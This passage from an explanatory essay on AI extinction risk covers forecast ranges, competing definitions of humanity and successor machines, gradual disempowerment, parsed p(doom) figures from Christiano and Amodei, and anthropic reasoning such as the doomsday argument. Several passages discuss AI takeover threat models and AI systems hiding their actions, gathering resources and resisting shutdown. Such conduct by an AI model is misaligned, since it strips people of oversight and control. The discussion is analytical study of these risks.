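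People who don't know the probability can give a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the full range of possibilities because a single average can mislead. But some ranges are too wide to be useful. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) describes the safety assessments for a particle collider that opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000. Physicists considered whether it might set off a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Most thought this vanishingly unlikely on theoretical grounds, but their upper limits on the yearly risk ran from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. With six billion people alive, the first limit means up to 120,000 expected deaths a year, and the second means up to about one every 80 years.

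Forecasters can also practise on smaller events. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. Their forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked as time passes. Beard and colleagues suggest betting on near misses, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would die out. These records are most useful if large disasters have the same causes as small ones. They would be much less useful for judging the risk from the deceptive AI that MIRI fears.

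Some decisions don't need a precise figure. Gowers agreed to advise the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. For a public decision, suppose a government is confident only that the risk of extinction over the next decade lies between 0.1% and 30%, and values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. It is considering two policies:

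- Better security at AI laboratories would cost $10 billion and remove one hundredth of the risk. This is worth the money if the risk is above about 0.013%, so the government can go ahead without settling on a number.
- A worldwide halt would cost $100 trillion and remove half the risk. This is worth it only if the risk is above 2.5%, which falls inside the government's range.

To decide on the halt, the government has to judge which part of the range is more likely. If it refuses, it will probably carry on as before, which would be the right choice if the probability is 1% but a terrible one if it is 20%.

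Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked why the policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor seem confident themselves when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could know this.

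If the argument that no probability can be given is right, it counts against LeCun's certainty as much as Yudkowsky's. A lack of comparable past cases doesn't make the risk small, and calling it zero requires at least as much evidence as calling it 10%.

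## Whether a humanity that is transformed or replaced has survived

Better evidence could narrow many disagreements about extinction, but not all of them. Suppose two people agree that in 2300 no member of *Homo sapiens* will be alive, and that conscious machines descended from today's AI will be composing music and exploring the galaxy. One calls this the end of humanity and the other calls it humanity's next stage. They make the same forecast but disagree about what the word "humanity" covers and, more fundamentally, about what makes humanity worth preserving.

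Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that two people may both say they oppose human extinction even though one wants to preserve our species and the other would be glad to see something better replace it.

### Three accounts of the end of humanity

Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, distinguishes a narrow meaning of "human extinction" from a broad one. Most people use the narrow meaning, that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Many futurists also count our successors as human, even if they are very different from us and not biological, so on the broad meaning humanity goes extinct only if the species dies out and leaves no successors. Some add that a successor must have a moral status comparable to ours, which would exclude a planet of unthinking factories.

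Nick Bostrom cares more about what becomes of humanity's potential than about which species is alive. In 2013 he divided existential catastrophes into four classes based on the idea of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest they could ever be.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
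- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent life from Earth. Read literally, this includes a superintelligence that killed everyone, so the death of every human being would not count as human extinction. That outcome could still be a flawed realisation. One of Bostrom's examples of that class is a rich and capable civilisation of machines without conscious experience, and a superintelligence that filled the galaxy with paperclips would be no better.

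*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) avoids this problem by distinguishing the biological species from its prospects. It treats the death of every *Homo sapiens* as an existential catastrophe, but only on the stated assumption that their extinction would also end humanity's future. Anyone who thinks successors could carry on that future has to drop the assumption and explain what would count as continuity.

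Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, begins with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings, and tests it on stories in which people are still alive but humanity seems, in some sense, to have ended. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She also discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's case in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that anyone came before. Frick thinks the species survives in that case but that much of what we mean by humanity does not.

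These stories suggest that humanity consists of what people can do, such as reasoning, making art and living well together. Finneron-Burns also requires human bodies, because she does not accept that machines that did the same things would be humanity too. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that it has ended in her three stories and also when machines replace us.

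If survival requires flourishing, then a century in which everyone lived wretchedly, followed by recovery, would mean that humanity had gone extinct and come back. That is not how people use the word "extinct". It seems better to say that humanity had survived but lost much of what made it valuable. Finneron-Burns recognises this distinction when she asks whether Frick thinks flourishing is part of what humanity is or only part of what gives it value, but her own definition does not separate the two. That suits her purpose of capturing what people want to preserve, but it makes the definition a poor one for forecasters, who would have to decide how miserable people must be before they no longer count as humanity.

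### Four cases

The table applies these accounts to four possible futures. It assumes that each change is permanent.

| Future | Has the species ended? (Torres, narrow) | Has it ended without successors? (Torres, broad) | Is it an existential catastrophe? (Bostrom) | Has humanity ended? (Finneron-Burns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something kills everyone and no intelligent machines remain | Yes | Yes | Yes, human extinction | Yes |
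| People live on under AI control | No | No | Yes, if the loss of potential is drastic | Only if they lose reason, culture or flourishing |
| People change themselves into another species over generations | Yes | No | Not if the result is good | Probably, since she requires human bodies |
| People die out and machines carry on | Yes | No, if the machines count as successors | Depends on whether the machines' future is worth having | Yes |

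The accounts agree only about the first future, which a large enough asteroid might cause. Hubinger's warning that AI could kill all humans belongs in the last row, because the AI would still exist afterwards. The accounts therefore disagree about the scenario that dominates the current debate. Someone who agrees with MIRI that a superintelligence would kill everyone could still deny that this would be a catastrophe, if they thought the superintelligence would make good use of the universe. MIRI thinks it almost certainly would not.

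Under Finneron-Burns's definition, whether humanity has survived under AI control depends on how people live. If they were healthy, educated and creative, humanity would have survived, even though they could never again change the direction of their civilisation. Bostrom might still see an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost so much of its potential. If the AI forbade art and science, both would probably consider the outcome terrible.

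Becoming another species is the least alarming of the four, perhaps because it has happened before. Our ancestors belonged to earlier species of the genus *Homo*, and nobody mourns the change. Children would always closely resemble their parents, so no generation would obviously be the last human one. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in this happening again, and she doesn't give her own verdict. Natural selection would take far longer than a few decades to produce a new species. Genetic engineering could be faster, and people might one day copy their minds onto computers. For the coming decades, though, the future in which machines carry on without us matters much more.

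### The case for and against welcoming successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for welcoming intelligent machines in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded them as humanity's descendants, which would inherit our knowledge and culture and in time surpass their makers. If you value humanity for its curiosity and achievements, Moravec's machines would preserve what you value, and they could carry it to places where human bodies could never live.

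Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that a succession to AI, or to people greatly enhanced by it, is inevitable. He argues that no single authority runs the world, so nobody can impose one view of what should happen; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level; and that the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time. He suggests that people could think of such agents as their offspring and be proud of them.

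Sutton's claim is mainly a forecast, and it could be wrong. Governments had no world authority above them when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although the temptation to cheat was much smaller than it would be with superintelligence. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't follow that people should welcome the outcome or hurry it along, just as the inevitability of death is no reason to welcome or hasten it.

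The comparison with children also overlooks that children rarely kill their parents, and that parents spend years passing on their values with reasonable success. If MIRI is right about training, an AI might inherit humanity's knowledge without its values. Moravec's argument is strongest for machines that share our values and take over after people have freely stepped aside. It gives no reason to welcome a machine that kills its makers and pursues a goal of no value to them, such as making paperclips.

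Some philosophers give a more general argument for counting successors as part of humanity. Torres explains it with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years. But if extinction is so bad because no one would live in the future, it is much less bad when successors would. Toby Ord accordingly says that his use of "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that people create.

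Derek Shiller takes this reasoning furthest. As Finneron-Burns reports, he argues that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than ours, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources we now use. His conclusion follows only if creating better lives can justify ending existing ones. By the same logic, a government could be justified in killing you and giving your house to a new person who would be happier. Most people would therefore reject this logic, though they could still agree with Shiller that an artificial being's happiness matters as much as a person's.

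Torres describes another approach, which separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. If only the process is bad, it is bad because of the suffering and the lives cut short, and leaving successors doesn't change that. Killing eight billion people would then be just as terrible even if a splendid machine civilisation followed. But if people chose to have no more children and died of old age, there would be little to object to on this view, whether or not machines took over.

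Finneron-Burns borrows a different objection from Bernard Williams. It matters to us whether humans or robots write the symphonies, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. It may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but our reasons for acting don't have to hold from that point of view. This explains the reluctance many people feel without requiring them to find special merit in human bodies. It is less good at showing where kinship should stop. People have often wrongly limited it to their own nation or race, and someone who grew up with conscious machines might feel it for them too.

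Many of the arguments for successors also assume that the machines would be conscious. In Finneron-Burns's example, they feel emotions and enjoy their leisure. If they felt nothing, no one would benefit from the better lives that Shiller has in mind. There is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, so a deliberate handover would risk the future on a guess. This is a strong reason to wait, even for someone who finds Moravec's vision attractive.

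Torres calls transhumanists and longtermists who favour a successor species "pro-extinctionist", arguing that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans. (Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human limits, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.) The label fits Shiller but is less fair to Bostrom, who says that a change of species "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and that a lot depends on what we change into. He can believe this without wanting anybody to disappear. But Torres is right that people should ask anyone who promises to protect "humanity" whether the promise includes them.

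### Losing control without a killing event

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people might lose control of their future without an attack or a moment of takeover, a process they called gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. If AI takes over the work, that dependence disappears, and people lose some of the influence it gave them.

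Firms now have to attract workers and please customers. If AI systems did most of the work, people's wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to care what people wanted to buy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that got its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces could ignore its citizens more easily, even if it still held elections. People have also always created and passed on the culture they live by. If machines did most of this, ideas could spread widely without benefiting people.

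These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from automation could fund lobbying and advertising for more of it, and a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. Each step might be sensible. For example, a hospital would save lives by handing diagnosis to a machine that did it better than doctors. The problem could arise without any AI deceiving anyone or seeking power for itself. Making each system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent it, because the owners would use obedient systems to compete.

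The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the loss would be permanent. People often hand over decisions and take them back when they dislike the results. They might also keep their influence by owning the machines or taxing those who do, and they could ask trustworthy AI advisers to warn them when they were giving up too much. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. A country that depends heavily on AI but can still replace it meets neither condition.

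It is also unclear whose influence matters. Most people who ever lived had almost no say in how their country was run, though the people who ran it were human. If a hundred billionaires with AI systems that obeyed them ruled the world forever, humans would still be in control, but nearly everyone would be powerless. A forecaster who gives a probability for "human disempowerment" should say whether it includes this case.

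Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a safeguard, might give institutions time to adapt, but it could also make the danger harder to notice. A takeover attempt might frighten governments into acting, whereas a hospital's gradual purchases of AI systems may never look like an emergency.

Because gradual disempowerment involves no disaster, people can easily leave it out of their calculations. Write C for a catastrophe caused by AI that is large enough to threaten civilisation, and E for any permanent ending, whether extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Then, as Sienicki and Sienicki show, the total risk has two parts:

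P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of leading to a permanent ending. That is a 3% risk. If there is also a 4% chance of gradually losing control in the other 90% of futures, that adds 3.6%, for a total of 6.6%. Someone who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of the risk, because they would be treating the chance of gradual loss of control as zero.

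### Christiano's separate figures

One person can give different estimates depending on which outcome is being estimated. In 2023 Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes because he was tired of people misinterpreting his numbers. He defined "powerful AI" as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
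| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% combines 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo. Christiano chose these parts so that they would not overlap. Adding the table's main figures of 22%, 20% and 46% would give a meaningless 88%, because it would count some futures three times.

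A journalist could accurately report Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what "doom" meant, but none of these is a probability of extinction. The 20% is his probability that most people die within the ten years. He defined "most people" as more than half, so a disaster that killed five billion and left three billion would count. Extinction would count too, so his probability for it within the ten years could not be higher than 20%, but it could be much lower. In more than half of the futures he considered ruined, most people are still alive when the ten years are up. He thought that a world under AI control might not be terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average.

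Christiano warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. The difference between 20% and 22% is therefore meaningless. The difference between 20% and 46% could also be noise if he had guessed them on separate days, but here it comes from the definitions. Ruined futures include those with mass death and many others, so his number for them would be higher whatever number he chose for mass death.

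He put the chance that AI systems built by people would take over at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. (The other seven points of his 22% were for AI systems that those systems would build later.) His 2026 warnings covered shorter periods and partly assumed development at full speed, so the difference between the old and new figures doesn't measure how much he changed his mind.

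When adding up the 46%, even Christiano labelled the 9% for mass death a probability of "extinction". He admitted that this was imprecise after a reader asked about the difference.

People also differ in how much of their p(doom) is the risk of extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction therefore makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's total, but at most 43% of Christiano's. Christiano's overall figure is nearly four times Buterin's, but his probability of extinction is at most a little over twice Buterin's and may be no higher.

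### What Amodei's 25% refers to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the most widely repeated estimates at a public event in Washington in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well".

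He did not mention extinction, a time period or a condition. Since the question was about p(doom), he probably meant to include extinction, but "really, really badly" could also cover a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a billion people. His two numbers add up to 100%, so either he counted every merely disappointing future as very bad or very good, or he was speaking loosely. His probability of extinction can't be more than 25%, and it would equal 25% only if he thought everyone would die in every very bad future.

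The meaning began to shift in the same Axios article, which explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* referred to "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all". Most readers would take that to mean extinction, but the headline attached the same 25% to job losses and security risks. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a "society-ending disaster", which many people might survive.

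A year later, during the uproar over Coxon's resignation, Axios quoted Amodei correctly but listed his words with Hinton's odds of human extinction and a figure from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. It presented all three as examples of influential people taking Hubinger's position. A hurried reader could think Amodei had put the chance of extinction at one in four.

Another Axios article from the same day gave Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". The lower end of the range may come from an interview in Fortune (2023), where he put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". Going wrong is a milder outcome than going "really, really badly", but the words alone don't show whether he meant the difference. If he did, he had become considerably more worried by 2025, because he gave a higher probability to something worse. If he meant the same thing by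 both phrases, his estimate had risen only slightly.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". His view is consistent with a 25% chance of something very bad, but also with a 5% or 60% chance.

### Evidence for different outcomes

To support a claim of extinction, forecasters need evidence about the last survivors, the kind of evidence Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND looked for. Evidence that AI could crash the financial system or even kill a billion people would not show that nobody could survive the aftermath. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an argument that civilisation would collapse does not by itself show that humanity would go extinct.

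Judging whether a collapse was permanent would require evidence about whether the survivors and their descendants could rebuild. Survivors might have lost their factories but kept their libraries, or they might have nobody left who could read the books. A century without recovery would show that rebuilding was slow, but to show that it would never happen, someone would have to identify an obstacle that later generations could not remove.

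Evidence about takeover comes mainly from AI systems and the people who supervise them. The main questions are whether the systems can hide what they are doing, gather resources and resist being shut down, and whether anyone would notice in time. Such evidence affects the probability of extinction only indirectly. If the chance of a takeover is 30%, and a takeover has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction by this route is 6%. New evidence of deception might double the chance of a takeover to 60%, which would raise the risk of extinction to 12%. Evidence that AI systems cared slightly about people might instead halve the chance that a takeover kills everyone, which would lower the risk of extinction to 3% but leave a takeover as likely as before.

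Tests of individual AI systems would reveal much less about gradual disempowerment, because every system might be working as intended. Researchers could look at what share of national income goes to workers, how often courts overturn automated decisions, and whether any large organisation has managed to stop using AI after coming to depend on it. A falling share for workers would suggest that they were losing bargaining power, but it would not show that the loss was permanent, particularly if they could still vote for higher taxes on the owners of AI systems.

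Christiano thought in 2023 that the world was fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover or other lasting failures. Survivors of a disaster can try to recover, but people who survive a takeover may lack the power to reverse it. If he is correct, humanity's recovery from past plagues and wars is better evidence against extinction than against a permanent loss of control.

Some evidence could even count against one outcome and in favor of another. Suppose a government learned to keep powerful AI perfectly obedient. The risks of an AI takeover and of extinction caused by a disobedient AI would fall sharply. But that government would also have an army and a police force that never refused an order, so its citizens might be unable to remove it.

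## What humanity's survival so far shows

*Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years of eruptions, asteroid impacts, ice ages and plagues. Researchers can use this record to calculate an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Some philosophers and physicists go further and argue that the number of people born so far is evidence about how many more will be born.

### The limit on natural extinction

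Anyone who added up the risks from known natural hazards might omit one that no one has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by using only the length of time that humanity has survived. They assume that nature gives our species the same small probability of extinction every year. If that rate is m, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − m)ᵗ, which for small rates is almost exactly

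e^(−mt)

where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the luckier humanity must have been to last 200,000 years. To find the rate at which this would have taken one-in-a-million luck, set e^(−200,000m) equal to 0.000001. Then 200,000m must be about 13.8, so m is about 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year.

If we assume that humanity had at least a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, the limit falls to 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

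| Record of survival | Luck needed at the limit | Limit on yearly risk | Limit over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.2% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 0.03% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | One in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 0.003% |

The true risk could be far below all three limits. The formula gives the chance that humanity would have survived this long if a certain rate were correct. The chance that the rate is correct also depends on what you believed beforehand. But someone choosing between a rate of 1 in 14,000 and a rate near zero would have to start out thinking the higher rate was a million times more likely just to end up undecided. The 1 in 87,000 limit is much easier to doubt, because humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving this long at that rate.

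The lowest limit may also understate the risk to a single species, because it is based on the survival of the whole genus. *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out during those two million years. The genus, which now has only one species left, survived only because it had other branches.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

If humans had died out 150,000 years ago, nobody would be here to work out that the extinction rate was high. Any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived so far. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the evidence. For example, if intelligent life needed ten million years without a large asteroid impact to evolve, all intelligent observers would find that their planet had gone that long without one, however common such impacts were.

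Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further stage, such as developing language or science, before anyone could examine the record, and they modelled the timing of that stage in four ways. In the simplest model, the stage is a single chance event, equally likely in any year. In the second, the chance rises over time, perhaps because the population grows. In the third, the stage requires several steps in order, and in the fourth, it takes a fixed amount of time.

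In the single-step model, the limits change little. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 14,000 limit loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 limit to about 1 in 53,000. In a very dangerous world, only people who developed science unusually quickly would live to use it. Suppose human species typically lasted 1,000 years but needed a million to produce scientists. Nearly all of them would die out first, and the few that succeeded would do so after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would therefore look back on a much shorter history than ours.

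The limit fails in the fixed-time model. If science always takes exactly 195,000 years to develop, every scientist will find at least 195,000 years of survival, however high the risk was. Only the last 5,000 years then count as evidence, and the chance of the record becomes e^(−m(t − T)), where T is the fixed period. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million, but the chance of surviving 5,000 years is 61%, so the record could no longer rule out a risk that high. The second and third models give similar results if they make early science almost impossible.

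Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing probably depended a good deal on chance.

People who could make art were still far from being able to date fossils, however. Science may have required farming, and farming may have required the warm, stable climate of the last 10,000 years or so. Our species had lived through only one earlier warm period between ice ages, which began about 130,000 years ago. If science did need such a climate, it was less likely to develop early than the African evidence suggests, though people might still have developed it during that earlier warm period.

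Evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival is a better check. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1 in 560,000. The typical human-like species lasted around 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years. These figures are all consistent with a yearly extinction risk well below the 1 in 14,000 limit.

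Very large volcanic eruptions are the most worrying natural threat. One estimate is that eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years. But they probably don't threaten the whole species. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. ÓhÉigeartaigh also concludes that extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely, but finds much greater uncertainty about threats that people create.

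### Fragile societies and new threats

The limit covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, cautions that even natural hazards may not meet this condition, because the way people live has changed so much. For most of the last 200,000 years, people lived without farms, cities or trade across oceans. Baum imagines a future catastrophe that only subsistence farmers could survive, at a time when none are left. He also argues that the long record is little evidence about the risk of civilisation collapsing, because civilisation did not exist for most of that time.

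Modern life also offers protection. There are far more people than before, they live in more places, and they can store food and watch for asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left these advantages out when they calculated their limit. By their figures, modern conditions would have to have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as before, or 870 times if the lowest limit is right, for it to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. Air travel might have done this, but only studies of modern epidemics could provide evidence for it.

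A long record of survival doesn't help us estimate the risk from a completely new threat. Dodos had lived on Mauritius for many thousands of years before Dutch sailors landed in 1598, and they were extinct within about a century. In 1597, an estimate based on their past survival would have given a very low extinction rate.

The same formula applies to nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years. If we rule out only the yearly extinction rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, we exclude rates above about 2.8%. But a rate of 2.8% would still mean a more than 50% risk of extinction over the next thirty years. Nobody has built superintelligence, so for that threat t is zero and e^(−mt) equals 1 whatever the rate. Humanity's survival so far is therefore equally compatible with Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom and LeCun's complete lack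 of worry.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie thought that our place in the order of human births is a reason to consider an early end to humanity more likely than we otherwise would. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far, though the figure depends on when one starts counting. If humanity spreads through the galaxy, many trillions may follow, and everyone alive today will have been among the first humans, whereas our position will have been fairly ordinary if humanity ends within a few centuries.

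Two urns illustrate the reasoning. One contains balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random, and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that number is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000 from the large one. The ball is therefore 100 times as likely to have come from the small urn, and the probability that the small urn was chosen rises from 50% to 99%.

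In the doomsday argument, you are the ball. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compares a "short" future, in which 200 billion people are ever born, with a "long" one, in which 200 trillion are. Suppose that before thinking about your own birth, you give the short future a 5% chance and the long one 95%. Your particular place in the order has a chance of 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one, so it is 1,000 times as likely in the short one. By Bayes' rule:

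P(short | your place) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 98%

The calculation depends on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all past, present and future observers. Whether you are number 60 billion or number 117 billion doesn't matter, because both futures include that position.

Even if the argument works, extinction may be a long way off. At the current pace of about 130 million births a year, it would take more than 600 years for total births in human history to reach 200 billion. The argument's effect on the coming decades depends on which futures you consider. Suppose you start with a 1% chance of extinction within thirty years (about 121 billion total births), a 50% chance that the total ends at 200 billion, and a 49% chance that it ends at 200 trillion. The argument raises the 1% only to about 3%,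 because almost all the probability goes to the 200 billion case. If you leave that case out and give the remaining 99% to 200 trillion, the 1% rises to 94%.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, accept the penalty for large populations but describe it as mild. It is mild when one estimate of the total population is twice another, but in Olum's example it is a factor of 1,000. Their claim that strong evidence from elsewhere can outweigh the penalty is more convincing. The penalty alone would lead the last person alive after a calamity to suspect that few people had ever lived, but that person would know far too much history to believe it.

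Olum describes a stranger consequence of the doomsday argument. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and an explosion would do great damage on Earth but leave survivors. Humanity resolves that if the star explodes, it will colonise space and eventually produce a thousand times as many people as it otherwise would. An explosion would now put us among the earliest humans, so by the doomsday argument its probability falls from 90% to less than 1%. The same reasoning applies even if the star has already exploded and the light has not yet reached us. Nobody can prevent a past explosion by making plans, so Olum concludes that the reasoning must be wrong somewhere.

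### The reply and its cost

The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks found a way to cancel the effect, and Olum defends it. They argue that you are more likely to exist at all if the future has more people in it, so you should multiply the probability of each future by the number of people in it before considering your place in the order of births. Bostrom calls this the self-indication assumption.

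In Olum's example, the odds of a short future against a long one start at 5 to 95. They become 5 to 95,000 because the long future has 1,000 times as many people. But your place in the order of births is 1,000 times as likely in the short future, which brings the odds to 5,000 to 95,000, the same as 5 to 95. The chance of a short future is therefore 5% again, and the only way to improve the estimate is to study the actual dangers.

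Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, traces the disagreement over the doomsday argument to how we imagine observers being selected. Suppose a prison has one block with two cells and another with six, and the cells in each block are numbered from 1. A prisoner who knows only that he is in cell 2 should think the two blocks equally likely, since each has one cell with that number. But suppose instead that a warden tosses a coin to choose a block, picks a prisoner from it at random, and finds that he is in cell 2. The chance of this was 1 in 2 if the coin chose the small block and 1 in 6 if it chose the large one, so the prisoner is now 75% likely to be in the small block. The doomsday argument works if we resemble the prisoner the warden picks, but not if we resemble the first prisoner. Garisto thinks the assumptions it needs are somewhat unreasonable.

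Both prison blocks exist, but only one of humanity's possible futures will happen, so it is much less obvious that people who might never exist should count in the same way as real prisoners. Bostrom and Ćirković press this objection in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In 2100, physicists have two equally good theories of the universe. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and a simple experiment would show which is correct. The philosopher tells them not to bother, saying that the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

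Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally likely, but suggests that they may not, because a theory might be less believable the larger the universe it requires. Bostrom and Ćirković reply with an example in which the two possible universes are the same size, but one is much more densely populated. The philosopher bets $10,000 on the crowded universe and loses when an experiment favors the emptier one. The experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, but he had considered the emptier universe a trillion times less likely, so he still thinks he was right and bets again.

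This is a serious objection to the self-indication assumption, but it doesn't show that the doomsday argument is right. Bostrom and Ćirković themselves consider that argument inconclusive, because its result depends on which observers you count yourself among, and you can reasonably choose a group for which it gives no reason to expect extinction sooner. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, finds both positions presumptuous because they reach near certainty without any evidence about space travel. The doomsday argument concludes that humanity will almost certainly never fill the galaxy, while the self-indication assumption starts from near certainty that it will.

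The doomsday argument can also be rejected without the self-indication assumption. Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, asks what you should believe if you forgot the date. You might then be living in some distant century, and allowing for that would make a long future seem more likely. Learning the date again would return you to your original estimate. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, drops the disputed probabilities and asks only what people should do, given what they care about. He concludes that they have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

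Philosophers have not settled which of these replies is right. But everyone in the dispute needs a starting probability, such as the 5% in Olum's example, and this probability has to come from evidence about the dangers themselves.

### Gott's rule

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that seems to need no such evidence. The rule rests on the Copernican principle, the idea that we don't occupy a special position. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of that life. At the start of that stretch, one fortieth of the life is over, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, one fortieth remains, so the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives a 95% chance that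 its future will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million years.

The same idea gives a probability for any shorter period. If humanity is going to end within the next 50 years, then today falls in the last 50 years of its life, and the chance that a random moment does so is

chance of ending = coming amount / (past amount + coming amount)

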